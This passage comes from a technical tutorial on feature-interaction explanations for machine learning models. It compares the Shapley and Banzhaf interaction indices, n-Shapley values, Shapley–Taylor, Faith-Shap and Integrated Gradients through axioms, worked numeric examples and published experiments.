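I(S) = Σ m(K) / (|K| − |S| + 1), summed over all sets K that contain S.

The pair "never" and "fails" gets all of its own coefficient of 4 and half of the triple's 3, which is again 5.5.

As with Möbius coefficients, a positive score indicates synergy and a negative score indicates redundancy. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a classifier that detects French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word barely changes the output, but replacing all of them changes it completely. If either of two French words is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, and both together also give 1, the pair's derivative at the empty context is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

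Features can interact even when their score is zero. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal explain in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that a zero derivative for three features means only that they do not interact all at once. Any two of them may still interact strongly. Opposite effects can also cancel in the average. If a pair's derivative is 3 without a third feature and −3 with it, the pair scores 0, although the two features interact in both contexts. The triple's score of −6 would reveal the reversal, but an explanation of order 2 does not include scores for triples.

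### Why these weights

Grabisch and Roubens, who supplied the axioms in 1999, wrote that as far as they knew, no one in cooperative game theory had studied interaction before. But Fujimoto and colleagues trace the pair index to Guillermo Owen, who proposed it in 1972. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it about twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to larger sets.

The axioms narrow the possible interaction scores one at a time. Linearity makes the score of S a weighted sum of the values of v. The next axiom requires that a feature that adds the same amount to every set not interact with any other feature, which leaves only weighted sums of discrete derivatives. Symmetry then requires the weights to depend only on the sizes of the sets, since the features' names should not matter.

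The last condition relates pair scores to single scores. If we merge i and j into one feature, its value should be the value of i in a model without j, plus the value of j in a model without i, plus their interaction. In the three-word example, the merged word "never fails" adds 1 alone and 4 after "impress", so its Shapley value is 2.5. The Shapley value of "never" is −1 in the model without "fails", and that of "fails" is −2 in the model without "never". The interaction must be 2.5 − (−1) − (−2) = 5.5, which matches the average of the derivatives.

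Fujimoto and colleagues consider this last condition technical and "tailor-made". They replace it with a condition on partnerships, which are groups whose members contribute nothing until all of them are present, and get the same index.

### The Banzhaf version

The same argument applied to the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value leads to the Banzhaf interaction index, which is the unweighted average of Δ_S(T) over all 2^(n − |S|) contexts. With three features, the pairs still score 5.5, 1.5 and 1.5, because each pair has only two contexts and both indices weight them equally. The single-feature scores become 1.75, 0.75 and 3.75.

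The weights of the two indices differ far more when there are more features. A pair among 20 features has 262,144 contexts. The Shapley index gives 1/19 of the weight to the empty context and another 1/19 to the context with all the other features present. The Banzhaf index gives every context 1/262,144, so it mostly measures what happens when about half of the other features are masked.

The additive fit that weighted all eight masked sentences equally also gave the single scores of 1.75, 0.75 and 3.75. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) uses an older theorem that covers this case. If we fit a polynomial of degree k to all 2ⁿ outputs by ordinary least squares, the coefficients of the sets of size k are their Banzhaf interaction indices, but the coefficients of smaller sets generally are not.

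Patel and colleagues also chose four axioms with machine learning in mind, and proved that only the Banzhaf index satisfies all of them:

- The names of the features do not affect the scores.
- If two features merge into one, the merged feature's scores are the sums of the old ones, both alone and in interactions with other features.
- The set of all features scores its Möbius coefficient.
- If a model changes so that a set's derivative rises in some context and falls in none, the set's score rises.

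The condition on merging is the one that excludes the Shapley index. Patel and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that an explanation should not depend much on how a parser splits the text. For example, one parser may keep "isn't" whole and another may split it into "is" and "n't". In the three-word example, the merged "never fails" has a Banzhaf value of 2.5, which is the sum of the two words' separate values, 1.75 and 0.75. Its Shapley value is also 2.5, but the words' separate Shapley values sum to 3.

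They tested this on census data in which two columns record the same level of education, one as a category and one as a number. For one person, the two columns had Shapley interactions of −0.044 and 0.17 with marital status. These sum to 0.126, but the merged column's interaction with marital status was 0.23. For another person, the sum was −0.018 and the merged score was −0.077. The Banzhaf scores added up exactly, as the axiom requires.

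A decision tree trained on the same data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 illustrates the last axiom. For one married person with a capital gain of $6,021, the prediction from age and education alone is 0.15. Adding marital status raises it to 0.67, adding the capital gain leaves it at 0.15, and adding both raises it to 1.00. The pair's derivative in this context is 1.00 − 0.67 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.33. Patel and colleagues then changed the 0.67 in the tree to 0.01. The person's prediction stayed the same, but the derivative rose to 0.99 because a high prediction now required both features. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices also rose. Set-QII, an earlier measure, did not change because it only compares the full input with one in which the whole set is at its baseline.

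The Banzhaf index is consistent under merging but does not satisfy completeness. In the three-word example, its single scores sum to 6.25, while the output to explain is 7. Consistency under merging may matter more than completeness for text, where the division into features is often arbitrary, but probably not for a reader who wants shares of a prediction.

### Restoring the total

The scores of the Shapley index can add up to more than the total. Its single scores are the Shapley values 2, 1 and 4, which already sum to the total of 7 and include shares of every interaction. The pair scores count the same interactions again, which raises the sum to 7 + 5.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 15.5. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) therefore advises against reading the index as shares of a total. The index adds information about interactions to the Shapley values.

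*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) removes the double counting. Its n-Shapley values keep the index for sets of the largest size and correct the scores of smaller sets. The n in the name is the order k of the explanation, not the number of features. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) calls these scores k-SII.

At order 2, the correction takes half of each pair's score from each of its two members. For "never" this gives 2 − (5.5 + 1.5)/2 = −1.5. In general, the order-k score of S is

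Σ B_|K| × I(S ∪ K),

where K runs over the sets of other features for which S ∪ K has at most k members, including the empty set. The multipliers are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins B₀ = 1, B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0. They are the numbers that make the corrections cancel. At order 3, for example, the triple brings in its whole score once, takes half of it from each of three pairs, and returns a sixth to each of three words: 1 − 3/2 + 3/6 = 0.

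| Set | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| fails | 1 | −2.5 | −2 |
| impress | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| never, fails | | 5.5 | 4 |
| never, impress | | 1.5 | 0 |
| fails, impress | | 1.5 | 0 |
| never, fails, impress | | | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 7 |

At order 2, the explanation shows that "never" and "fails" each lower the score and that the pair raises it, which the Shapley values did not show. The last column is the Möbius transform. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the n-Shapley values always equal this transform when k reaches the number of features.

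The middle column has flaws because order 2 has no separate score for the triple. Each pair gains half of the triple's effect of 3, and each word loses a sixth of it. Both pairs with "impress" therefore score 1.5, although their coefficients are 0, and "impress" itself scores 2.5 instead of 3. Few readers would expect a positive triple effect to lower the scores of single words. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, two other complete indices, distribute the triple's effect differently.

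Even so, the order-2 scores describe the model much better than the Shapley values do. Adding up the scores of the words and pairs in a partial sentence gives a prediction of the model's output for it. Each of these predictions is off by 0.5, and R² over the eight masked inputs is 0.97, compared with −0.02 for the Shapley values.

### Order and additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg connect these scores to generalized additive models, or GAMs. A GAM of order k is a sum of functions that each depend on at most k features. A GAM of order 1 has one curve per feature, which a reader can plot and read. Order 2 adds functions of pairs of features. Every model is a GAM of some order, because a single function of all n features is a GAM of order n.

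The main theorem about n-Shapley values is that if a model is a GAM of order k, its order-k values recover the terms of the sum: the score of each set of features is that set's function evaluated at the input. Raising the order above k doesn't change the scores. This holds for the interventional value function, and for the conditional one if the features are independent. The Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap indices of order k recover the same terms. The order an explanation needs is therefore the size of the largest interaction in the model, measured with the same value function.

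The terms are recovered only relative to a baseline, as the example of x₁x₂ showed. Bordt and von Luxburg show a one-to-one correspondence between the value functions in which v(S) depends only on the kept features and the ways of writing the model as a sum. Choosing how to remove features therefore also determines how the model is split into terms.

The conditional version needs independent features because, as with x₁ + x₂ earlier, it turns a correlation in the data into an interaction.

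Bordt and von Luxburg checked the recovery in practice by training a GAM without interactions on census data about travel and running the standard KernelSHAP software on it. The scores for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. The theorem also explains why plotting a feature's Shapley values against the feature's value for many inputs usually gives a cloud of points around a curve. In their example of a classifier that predicts income, the cloud for age became thinner as the order rose from 1 to 2 to 4. At order 10, with all ten features' interactions separated out, each age had one score, because the scatter had come from interactions that lower orders included in the score for age.

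### How much interaction trained models contain

If most models were nearly additive, higher orders would rarely matter. Bordt and von Luxburg measured how far a model is from additive by averaging the sizes of the sets in its Möbius transform, with each set weighted by the absolute value of its coefficient. A purely additive model scores 1. In the three-word example, the absolute values of the coefficients total 6 for single words, 4 for a pair and 3 for the triple, so the score is (6 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13, or about 1.8.

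They compared four kinds of classifier on four tabular datasets with few features: a GAM without interactions, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input based on the most similar training examples. The amount of interaction varied widely between methods and datasets. A random forest that predicted income relied on interactions of very high order. Models with more interaction were not reliably more accurate. The GAM did fairly well throughout, although on the harder datasets some model with interactions was usually slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a lot of interaction and tended to be less accurate than the GAM.

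That classifier also shows that a model with a high order can be easy to explain. Naming the few training examples it used explains its prediction completely. Its Möbius transform is complicated because masking features changes which examples are nearest.

Some apparent high-order interaction comes from estimation error. The interventional value function is an average over data, so each v(S) is slightly wrong unless the average covers all the data, and the coefficient of a set of seven features combines 128 such values. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, whose only effect is one interaction of a known size. With up to a million samples per value, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one. With too few samples, false lower-order effects appeared. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on the travel data, 500 samples per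 value produced interactions of order 4 and 5 that partly disappeared with 5,000, while the single-feature effects were already accurate with 500. Anyone reporting strong high-order interactions should therefore also report how precisely they estimated v.

### Raising the order in a causal model

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* applies n-Shapley values to causal models, which describe how variables affect one another. Here v(S) is the expected outcome if an intervention set the features in S to their observed values. The resulting Shapley values are called do-Shapley values, after the "do" that marks an intervention in causal notation.

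Causal chains produce a typical pattern of redundancy. Suppose, in an invented example, that family income affects a student's admission score only by paying for tutoring. Setting income alone raises the expected score by 2, setting tutoring alone raises it by 5, and setting both also raises it by 5, because income makes no difference once tutoring is fixed. At order 1, the scores are 1 for income and 4 for tutoring. At order 2, they are 2 for income, 5 for tutoring and −2 for the pair. The order-2 scores give the full effect of each intervention and show that tutoring's effect includes all of income's.

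The study computes such scores for four datasets. One, on Brazilian housing, has a home's floor area as the outcome and eight inputs, including rent, property tax and the number of rooms. The explanation is a drawing of the causal graph in which node size shows the size of each single effect and link thickness shows the strength of each interaction. At k = 1 the drawing has only the eight nodes, sized by their do-Shapley values. At k = 2 it adds up to 28 links between pairs, and the node sizes change because pairwise interactions no longer count towards them. At k = 3 it adds up to 56 more links, each joining three nodes. At k = 8 it shows the Möbius transform, with up to 255 effects.

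The study concludes that higher orders give a finer picture of the causal structure, but the number of terms makes that picture harder to read, so users have to choose an order that suits their purpose. It did not test which order people understand best. In the housing example, an algorithm learned the causal graph from data, and the graph treats rent and property tax as causes of floor area, when the reverse seems more likely. The interactions at every order describe that learned model and may not tell us much about houses.

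### The cost of exact scores

Computing the index exactly from the formula, even for one pair, requires all 2ⁿ values of v. Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, show that this is often avoidable. They assume that the features are independent and that the index's weights depend only on the sizes of the sets, as they do for the Shapley and Banzhaf indices. Computing the index for a set of m features then reduces to computing the model's expected output under (n − m + 1)(m + 1) different input distributions. For a pair among 20 features, that is 57 expected values instead of about a million values of v.

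The method works by interpolation. Each feature takes its real value with some probability and a random value otherwise, with one probability for the features in the pair and another for the rest. Apart from a known factor, the expected output is a polynomial in two variables that encode these probabilities. Each coefficient is the sum of v over all sets with a given number of features inside the pair and a given number outside it, and the index can be computed from these sums alone. The coefficients can be found by computing the expected output at enough different probabilities and solving the resulting equations.

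The Banzhaf index is simpler still. For a set of m features, it takes 2^m expected values, so four for a pair, regardless of the total number of features. If "impress" is present with probability 1/2, the expected output is 4 with both "never" and "fails", 0.5 with only "never", −0.5 with only "fails" and 1.5 with neither. The index for the pair is 4 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 5.5.

Barceló and colleagues also prove the converse for indices that give the empty context some weight, as these two do. A fast way to compute the index would also give a fast way to compute the model's expected output. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to a polynomial factor, and scoring one pair is not fundamentally harder than scoring one feature. The total computation still grows with the number of sets scored.

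The type of model thus determines how hard the scores are to compute. Expected outputs are easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, so exact interaction scores are too. They are intractable in general for logistic regression, and therefore for neural networks, which include logistic regression as their simplest case. Particular structure can still help. In a causal graph, many interventions have the same effect because one variable blocks another. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* uses this to compute exact interactions from one value per group of equivalent interventions. Across 156 datasets, the number of groups was often far below 2ⁿ. Without such structure, users have to estimate the scores, for example by fitting a simpler model to the outputs, as in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026).

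## Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap: where interactions larger than k go

The axioms of the Shapley value determine how to score single features but not how to score pairs. In the three-word example, a complete method of order 2 must divide the triple's effect of 3 among the words and pairs. It could give 1 to each pair, 1 to each word, or 1.5 to each pair and −0.5 to each word. All of these add up to 3 and treat the words alike. Any complete method of order k must make such a choice when a model contains interactions of more than k features.

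The n-Shapley values give 1.5 to each pair and −0.5 to each word, as a by-product of correcting the totals of an older index. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap are each derived from a principle about how the scores should behave. Both return the Shapley values at k = 1 and the Möbius coefficients at k = n. For k in between, both assign an interaction of k or fewer features entirely to its own set, so they can differ only in how they distribute larger interactions. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues consider it an open question which extension of the Shapley value is right (*SHAP-IQ*, 2023).

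### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues define the Shapley–Taylor index with random orderings, as for the Shapley value. A set with fewer than k features scores its own Möbius coefficient, whatever the ordering. A set S of exactly k features scores its discrete derivative in the context of the features that enter before any member of S. Averaged over all orderings, this is

I(S) = (k/n) × Σ Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, |T|),

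where the sum runs over all contexts T outside S.

For "never" and "fails" at k = 2, the derivative is 7 if "impress" comes before both words, which happens in a third of the orderings, and 4 otherwise. The pair's score is the average, 5. For each of the other two pairs, the derivative is 3 if the remaining word comes before both and 0 otherwise, so each pair scores 1. The single words keep their coefficients of −1, −2 and 3, and the six scores sum to 7.

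The triple's effect of 3 is split equally among the pairs. In general, an interaction of t features, with t larger than k, gives 1/C(t, k) of its effect to each of its subsets of size k and nothing to smaller subsets. The split is equal for the same reason as in the Shapley value. The interaction contributes to the derivative of S only if all its other members are already present, so S must consist of the last k members to enter, and each subset of size k is equally likely to be last.

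The interaction distribution axiom makes this rule unique. It applies to models that output a constant when every feature in some set T is present, and 0 otherwise. Any smaller set inside T must then score zero if it has fewer than k features. Dhamdhere and colleagues combine this axiom with linearity, symmetry, completeness and a condition that a feature that always adds the same amount has no interactions. If T has more than k features, every set with a member outside T scores zero, and so does every set with fewer than k features. Symmetry and completeness then require the remaining sets, the subsets of T with k features, to share the effect equally.

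The axiom is meant to keep higher-order effects out of lower-order scores. It cannot keep them out of the order-k scores, which mix interactions of size k with shares of all larger interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this and note that raising k reduces the mixing but lengthens the explanation.

### The Taylor series behind the name

Shapley–Taylor scores have the same structure as a Taylor series that stops early. The series approximates a function from its derivatives at one point, and a remainder term accounts for the difference.

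Suppose each word in the example is present with probability p, independently of the others. The expected output is then

g(p) = (−1 − 2 + 3)p + 4p² + 3p³ = 4p² + 3p³.

The function g rises from g(0) = 0, the baseline output, to g(1) = 7, the output on the full sentence. For any model, the coefficient of pʲ is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all sets of j features. At order k, the Taylor series around p = 0 stops just before the pᵏ term, and its terms give the scores of all sets with fewer than k features. The remainder gives the scores of the sets with k features. At k = 2 in the example, the linear term is 0, the sum of the three single scores, and the remainder is 7, the sum of the pair scores.

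The remainder also determines each pair's share. Let D(p) be the expected derivative of a pair when each other feature is present with probability p. The pair's score is the average of D(p) over p from 0 to 1, weighted by 2(1 − p). For "never" and "fails", D(p) = 4 + 3p, and the weighted average is again 5. The weight falls from 2 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1, so the index mostly measures how a pair interacts when few other features are present.

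### What Shapley–Taylor found in three models

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index at order 2 to a network that scores the sentiment of film reviews. They masked a word by setting its embedding vector to zero. They searched a hundred test sentences for strongly interacting word pairs and reported some interesting ones, giving each score as a fraction of the total change in output.

In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", a negation scored 0.778. The pair "both" and "inspiring" scored 0.1, an effect they describe as intensification. In a review beginning "A crisp psychological drama", the pair "A" and "crisp" scored 0.48, although "A" alone had almost no effect. They suggest that "crisp" matters more at the start of a review, and that "A" marks the start. In a sentence about the director John Polson, a pair containing "terrific" scored −0.545. They attribute this to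 the model giving less weight to praise in the third person, since reviewers usually write in the first.

The negation is what one would hope to find in such a model. The explanations of "A" and "terrific" are less certain, because each rests on one sentence and other explanations could fit. Moving "crisp" later in the sentence would be a simple way to test the explanation of "A".

Their second model was a random forest that predicts house prices from 13 features, trained on 385 of the 506 houses in a Boston dataset. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes. For example, when a house was cheaper than average, the single scores were negative and the pair scores were positive, because two bad features together lowered the price by less than the sum of their separate effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to correlation between the features.

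The third model, QANet, answers questions by selecting a passage from a paragraph. Earlier work had examined whether the model ignored important words in the question, but not which words in the paragraph it matched them with. Pair scores can show these matches. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the paragraph, and in another, "total touchdowns" in the question interacted with the same phrase in the paragraph.

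The inputs to the two text models had too many words for the exact formula. Dhamdhere and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients, a feature attribution based on the model's slopes, to choose a few influential words, then computed interactions only among those. This can miss a word whose interactions cancel out in its single score, and interaction attributions are most useful for such words.

### Faith-Shap: the best polynomial fit

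*Faith-Shap*, by Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, builds on the fact behind KernelSHAP, that Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted additive fit to v. They replace the additive model with a polynomial that has a term for every set of up to k features:

g(S) = Σ E(T), summed over all subsets T of S with at most k members.

The scores E(T) are the values that minimise

Σ w(S) × [v(S) − g(S)]², summed over all sets S,

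where w(S) is the KernelSHAP weight. As in KernelSHAP, the fit must be exact for the empty and the full set, so E(∅) equals v(∅) and all the scores together sum to the output on the full input. If the model has no interactions of more than k features, the fit is perfect and, as *TT-FSI* (2026) notes, the scores recover v exactly.

Tsai and colleagues show that, among weighted fits, only the one with the KernelSHAP weights satisfies the interaction versions of Shapley's four axioms. Every weighted fit satisfies linearity. Symmetry requires a set's weight to depend only on its size, and completeness requires the empty and full sets to have infinite weight. The fourth axiom requires a feature that never changes the output to score zero, both alone and in every interaction.

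Replacing completeness with the Banzhaf index's condition on merged features gives the equal-weight polynomial fit mentioned earlier. Tsai and colleagues call the fit's coefficients the Faith-Banzhaf index.

Faith-Shap also has a closed form. With s for the size of S and t for the size of T,

E(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k − s) × [s/(k + s)] × C(k, s) × Σ m(T) × C(t − 1, k) / C(t + k − 1, k + s),

where the sum runs over every set T that contains S and has more than k members. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives simpler expressions for small k. At k = 2, an interaction of t features adds 6/(t(t + 1)) of its effect to each of its pairs and −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) to each of its single features. For a triple these shares are 1/2 and −1/6, the same as for n-Shapley values, so the two methods coincide on three words.

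The table gives the scores at k = 2 in the three-word example, with R² over all eight masked inputs.

| | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| never | −1 | −1.5 | −1.75 |
| fails | −2 | −2.5 | −2.75 |
| impress | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| never, fails | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| never, impress | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| fails, impress | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Prediction for the full sentence | 7 | 7 | 6.625 |
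| R² | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Shapley–Taylor is exact for single words but 1 too high for every pair of words. Faith-Shap, like the n-Shapley values, is off by 0.5 on each partial sentence. Faith-Banzhaf reduces every error to 0.375, but it is no longer exact on the full sentence or the empty one.

In both the Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap columns, adding half of each of a word's pair scores to its single score gives the word's Shapley value. For "never", this is −1 + (5 + 1)/2 = 2 under Shapley–Taylor and −1.5 + (5.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2 under Faith-Shap. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, prove that this always holds at k = 2 for both methods and for n-Shapley values. So the three methods divide the same Shapley value differently between a feature's own effect and its interactions.

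### Faith-Shap on text, and the number of model runs

Tsai and colleagues used Faith-Shap to explain a BERT language model that classifies film reviews from their first two sentences with 82% accuracy. They ran the model on 4,000 masked versions of each text. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored 0.818. In a review that called something "the only good element" of a poor film, "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but the pair scored −0.375. The pair "appalling waste" also had a positive score, 0.357, but for a different reason. Both words are negative, and together they lower the prediction by less than the sum of their separate effects.

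Shapley–Taylor and the Shapley interaction index picked out similar pairs in these reviews. Tsai and colleagues object more to the scores for single words. At order 2, Shapley–Taylor scores a single word by comparing a text containing only that word with an empty text, which they regard as trivial.

They also compared the average number of model runs each method needs to bring the mean squared error of its estimated pair scores below 0.001.

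| | Film reviews, 15 words | Bank marketing data, 17 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |

These numbers partly reflect how the scores were estimated. Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap by regression with a penalty that favours sparse solutions, and the other two indices by sampling orderings. In a regression, as with KernelSHAP, every run helps to estimate every score. The estimator in *SHAP-IQ* also uses every run for every score, and does so for all three indices by reweighting each run for each score. Unlike a regression, it can estimate a few chosen scores without the rest.

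The polynomial fit is useful even to someone who wants only Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) fits a polynomial with interaction terms to a sample of masked inputs, then converts its coefficients into Shapley values. The interaction terms improve the estimates because the polynomial follows the model more closely than an additive fit does.

### One interaction among four features

Three features are too few to distinguish Faith-Shap from n-Shapley values, so this example uses a model that outputs 1 when four particular features are all present and 0 otherwise. Its only non-zero Möbius coefficient is 1, for the set of all four features. The scores at k = 2 are as follows.

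| | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap | n-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each single feature | 0 | −1/5 | −1/4 |
| Each pair | 1/6 | 3/10 | 1/3 |
| Sum of 4 features and 6 pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These values match the formulas. Shapley–Taylor divides the effect among C(4, 2) = 6 pairs. For Faith-Shap, the shares at t = 4 are 6/20 for a pair and −4/20 for a single feature. For n-Shapley values, a pair keeps its Shapley interaction index, 1/(4 − 2 + 1) = 1/3. A single feature has a Shapley value of 1/4, and the correction subtracts half the sum of its three pair scores, leaving 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4.

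The Faith-Shap scores also follow directly from the fit. By symmetry, every feature has the same score a and every pair the same score b, and completeness requires 4a + 6b = 1. The polynomial then predicts a for one feature, 2a + b for two and 3a + 3b for three, while the model outputs 0 in each case. With the KernelSHAP weights, the error is smallest at a = −1/5 and b = 3/10.

| Features kept | Model | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap | n-Shapley |
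|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted squared error | | 0.271 | 0.138 | 0.146 |

The pair scores differ because each method weights contexts differently. If each other feature is present with probability p, the pair's expected derivative is p², since both of the others must be present. Shapley–Taylor averages this over p with weight 2(1 − p), which gives 1/6. The Shapley interaction index weights all values of p equally, which gives 1/3. Tsai and colleagues show that Faith-Shap's weight at k = 2 is 6p(1 − p), which is greatest when about half of the other features are present. The resulting score is 3/10.

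The methods differ more as the interaction grows. The next table, still at k = 2, shows how much of a pure interaction of size 1 goes to all single features together and to all pairs together.

| Features in the interaction | Shapley–Taylor: singles, pairs | Faith-Shap: singles, pairs | n-Shapley: singles, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | −0.8, 1.8 | −1, 2 |
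| 10 | 0, 1 | −1.45, 2.45 | −4, 5 |
| 20 | 0, 1 | −1.71, 2.71 | −9, 10 |

If an interaction among 20 features changes the output by 1, its n-Shapley pair scores sum to 10 and its single-feature scores sum to −9. Faith-Shap's pair scores would sum to less than 3, however many features interact. This is a good reason to prefer Faith-Shap to n-Shapley values for models that may contain interactions among many features.

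### The objections to each method

Tsai and colleagues argue that Shapley–Taylor favours sets of size k too strongly. It scores smaller sets only in the empty context and assigns everything else to the sets of size k.

They illustrate this with eleven people who can work on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A group of s ≥ 2 people produces s − p × C(s, 2), where p measures how badly any two people work together. One would expect each person to score about 1 and each pair about −p.

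| | Person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |

With p = 0.1, Shapley–Taylor gives pairs scores with the wrong sign. With p = 0.2, all its scores are zero because the full group of eleven produces nothing. A group of five still produces 3, and Faith-Shap's scores predict about 2.9 for it.

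The example is a hard case for Shapley–Taylor because the model behaves unusually on exactly the inputs that determine the single scores. If one person alone produced 1, the model would have no interactions above order 2, and both methods would give single scores of exactly 1 and pair scores of exactly −p. Still, the example shows how fragile the index can be. Changing 11 of the 2,048 possible outputs moves every single score from 1 to 0 and, at p = 0.1, every pair score from −0.1 to 0.1.

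Their other example has increasing returns. Each of eleven family members may run a wind turbine. A turbine earns 3, and x turbines cost x + 2 log(x + 1), except that a single turbine is free because the family already owns it. The second turbine lowers the total profit from 3 to about 1.8 because the first is then no longer free, but each turbine from the third on adds more than the one before. Faith-Shap gives 1.20 per person and 0.07 per pair. Shapley–Taylor gives 3 per person, because the first turbine is free, and −0.29 per pair to bring the total back down. For five people, the Shapley–Taylor scores predict about 12.1 and the Faith-Shap scores about 6.7. The true value is about 6.4.

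The objection to Faith-Shap is that it gives lower-order scores to a purely higher-order effect, which the interaction distribution axiom rules out. In the model with one four-way interaction, adding a feature never lowers the output, yet Faith-Shap gives every feature a score of −1/5.

Dhamdhere and colleagues made a similar objection to the Shapley interaction index, and their example also applies to Faith-Shap. The model is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + cx₁x₂x₃, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Shapley–Taylor gives 1 to each feature and c/3 to each pair. With the n-Shapley correction, the Shapley interaction index gives 1 − c/6 to each feature and c/2 to each pair. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − c/3, but their definition gives 1 − c/6.) On three features, Faith-Shap gives the same scores as this corrected index. When c = 12, both give every feature a score of −1, although adding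 a feature always raises the output, by 13 if the other two are present and by 1 otherwise.

The −1 is a coefficient in a curve that has to stay low for partial inputs and rise steeply at the end, and it can be interpreted only together with the pair scores of 6. It does not mean that the feature lowers the output. Shapley–Taylor's single scores are meaningful on their own, and computing all of them takes only n + 1 model runs.

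A majority vote among three features shows that both methods can mislead. Suppose the model outputs 1 if at least two of the three are present, and 0 otherwise. The derivative of a pair is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, so the Shapley interaction index of every pair is 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this unexpected for a model in which pairs decide the outcome. At k = 2, Shapley–Taylor gives 0 to each feature and 1/3 to each pair, which suggests that no feature matters alone. Faith-Shap gives 1/3 to each feature and 0 to each pair, which suggests that no pair interacts. Faith-Shap's explanation predicts the partial inputs better, with a squared error of 2/3 against 4/3 for Shapley–Taylor, but it hides the model's interactions.

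The choice therefore depends on what the scores are for. Faith-Shap is better for predicting the output on masked inputs, because its scores minimise the prediction error under its weights. Shapley–Taylor is better for learning what a small set of features does by itself. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly consider Shapley–Taylor's emphasis on sets of size k an advantage or a disadvantage depending on the goal.

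### The same set can have a different score at each order

The score of a set depends on k, because raising k leaves fewer interactions to reassign to smaller sets. In the three-word example, with the same model and input, "never" scores +2 at k = 1 under both methods. At k = 2 it scores −1 under Shapley–Taylor and −1.5 under Faith-Shap, and at k = 3 it scores −1 under both.

With the four-way interaction, the changes under Faith-Shap are less orderly.

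| k | Shapley–Taylor: single, pair, triple | Faith-Shap: single, pair, triple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, –, – | 1/4, –, – |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, – | −1/5, 3/10, – |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4 | 1/20, −1/5, 1/2 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

At k = 4, the whole effect of 1 belongs to the set of four. A pair's Faith-Shap score goes from 3/10 at k = 2 to −1/5 at k = 3, so a reader would see synergy in one explanation and redundancy in the other. A single feature's score changes sign twice as k increases. Under Shapley–Taylor, a set's score can change only once, because it includes shares of larger interactions when k equals the set's size and is the set's own Möbius coefficient at every higher k.

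The uncorrected Shapley interaction index gives a set the same score at every order. Tsai and colleagues consider this a weakness, because a complete method has to take into account which sets can receive a score. Pair scores from a complete method are therefore not comparable between explanations of order 2 and order 3, even for the same sentence and model.

Both methods recover the terms of a model that has no interactions of more than k features. If exact scores change when k rises, or the two methods disagree at the same k, the model must therefore contain larger interactions. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because the shares of several large interactions can cancel.

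## Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians

The Shapley value and the interaction indices built on it use a model's output only at points where each feature has either its input value or its baseline value. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, adds up each feature's effect along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. It gives one score per feature, so its order is 1. Integrated Hessians raises the order to 2 by applying Integrated Gradients to those scores.

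### Adding up slopes along a line

Let all the features move together from the baseline x′ to the input x, so that at time t, between 0 and 1, they have reached x′ + t(x − x′). The score of feature i is

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

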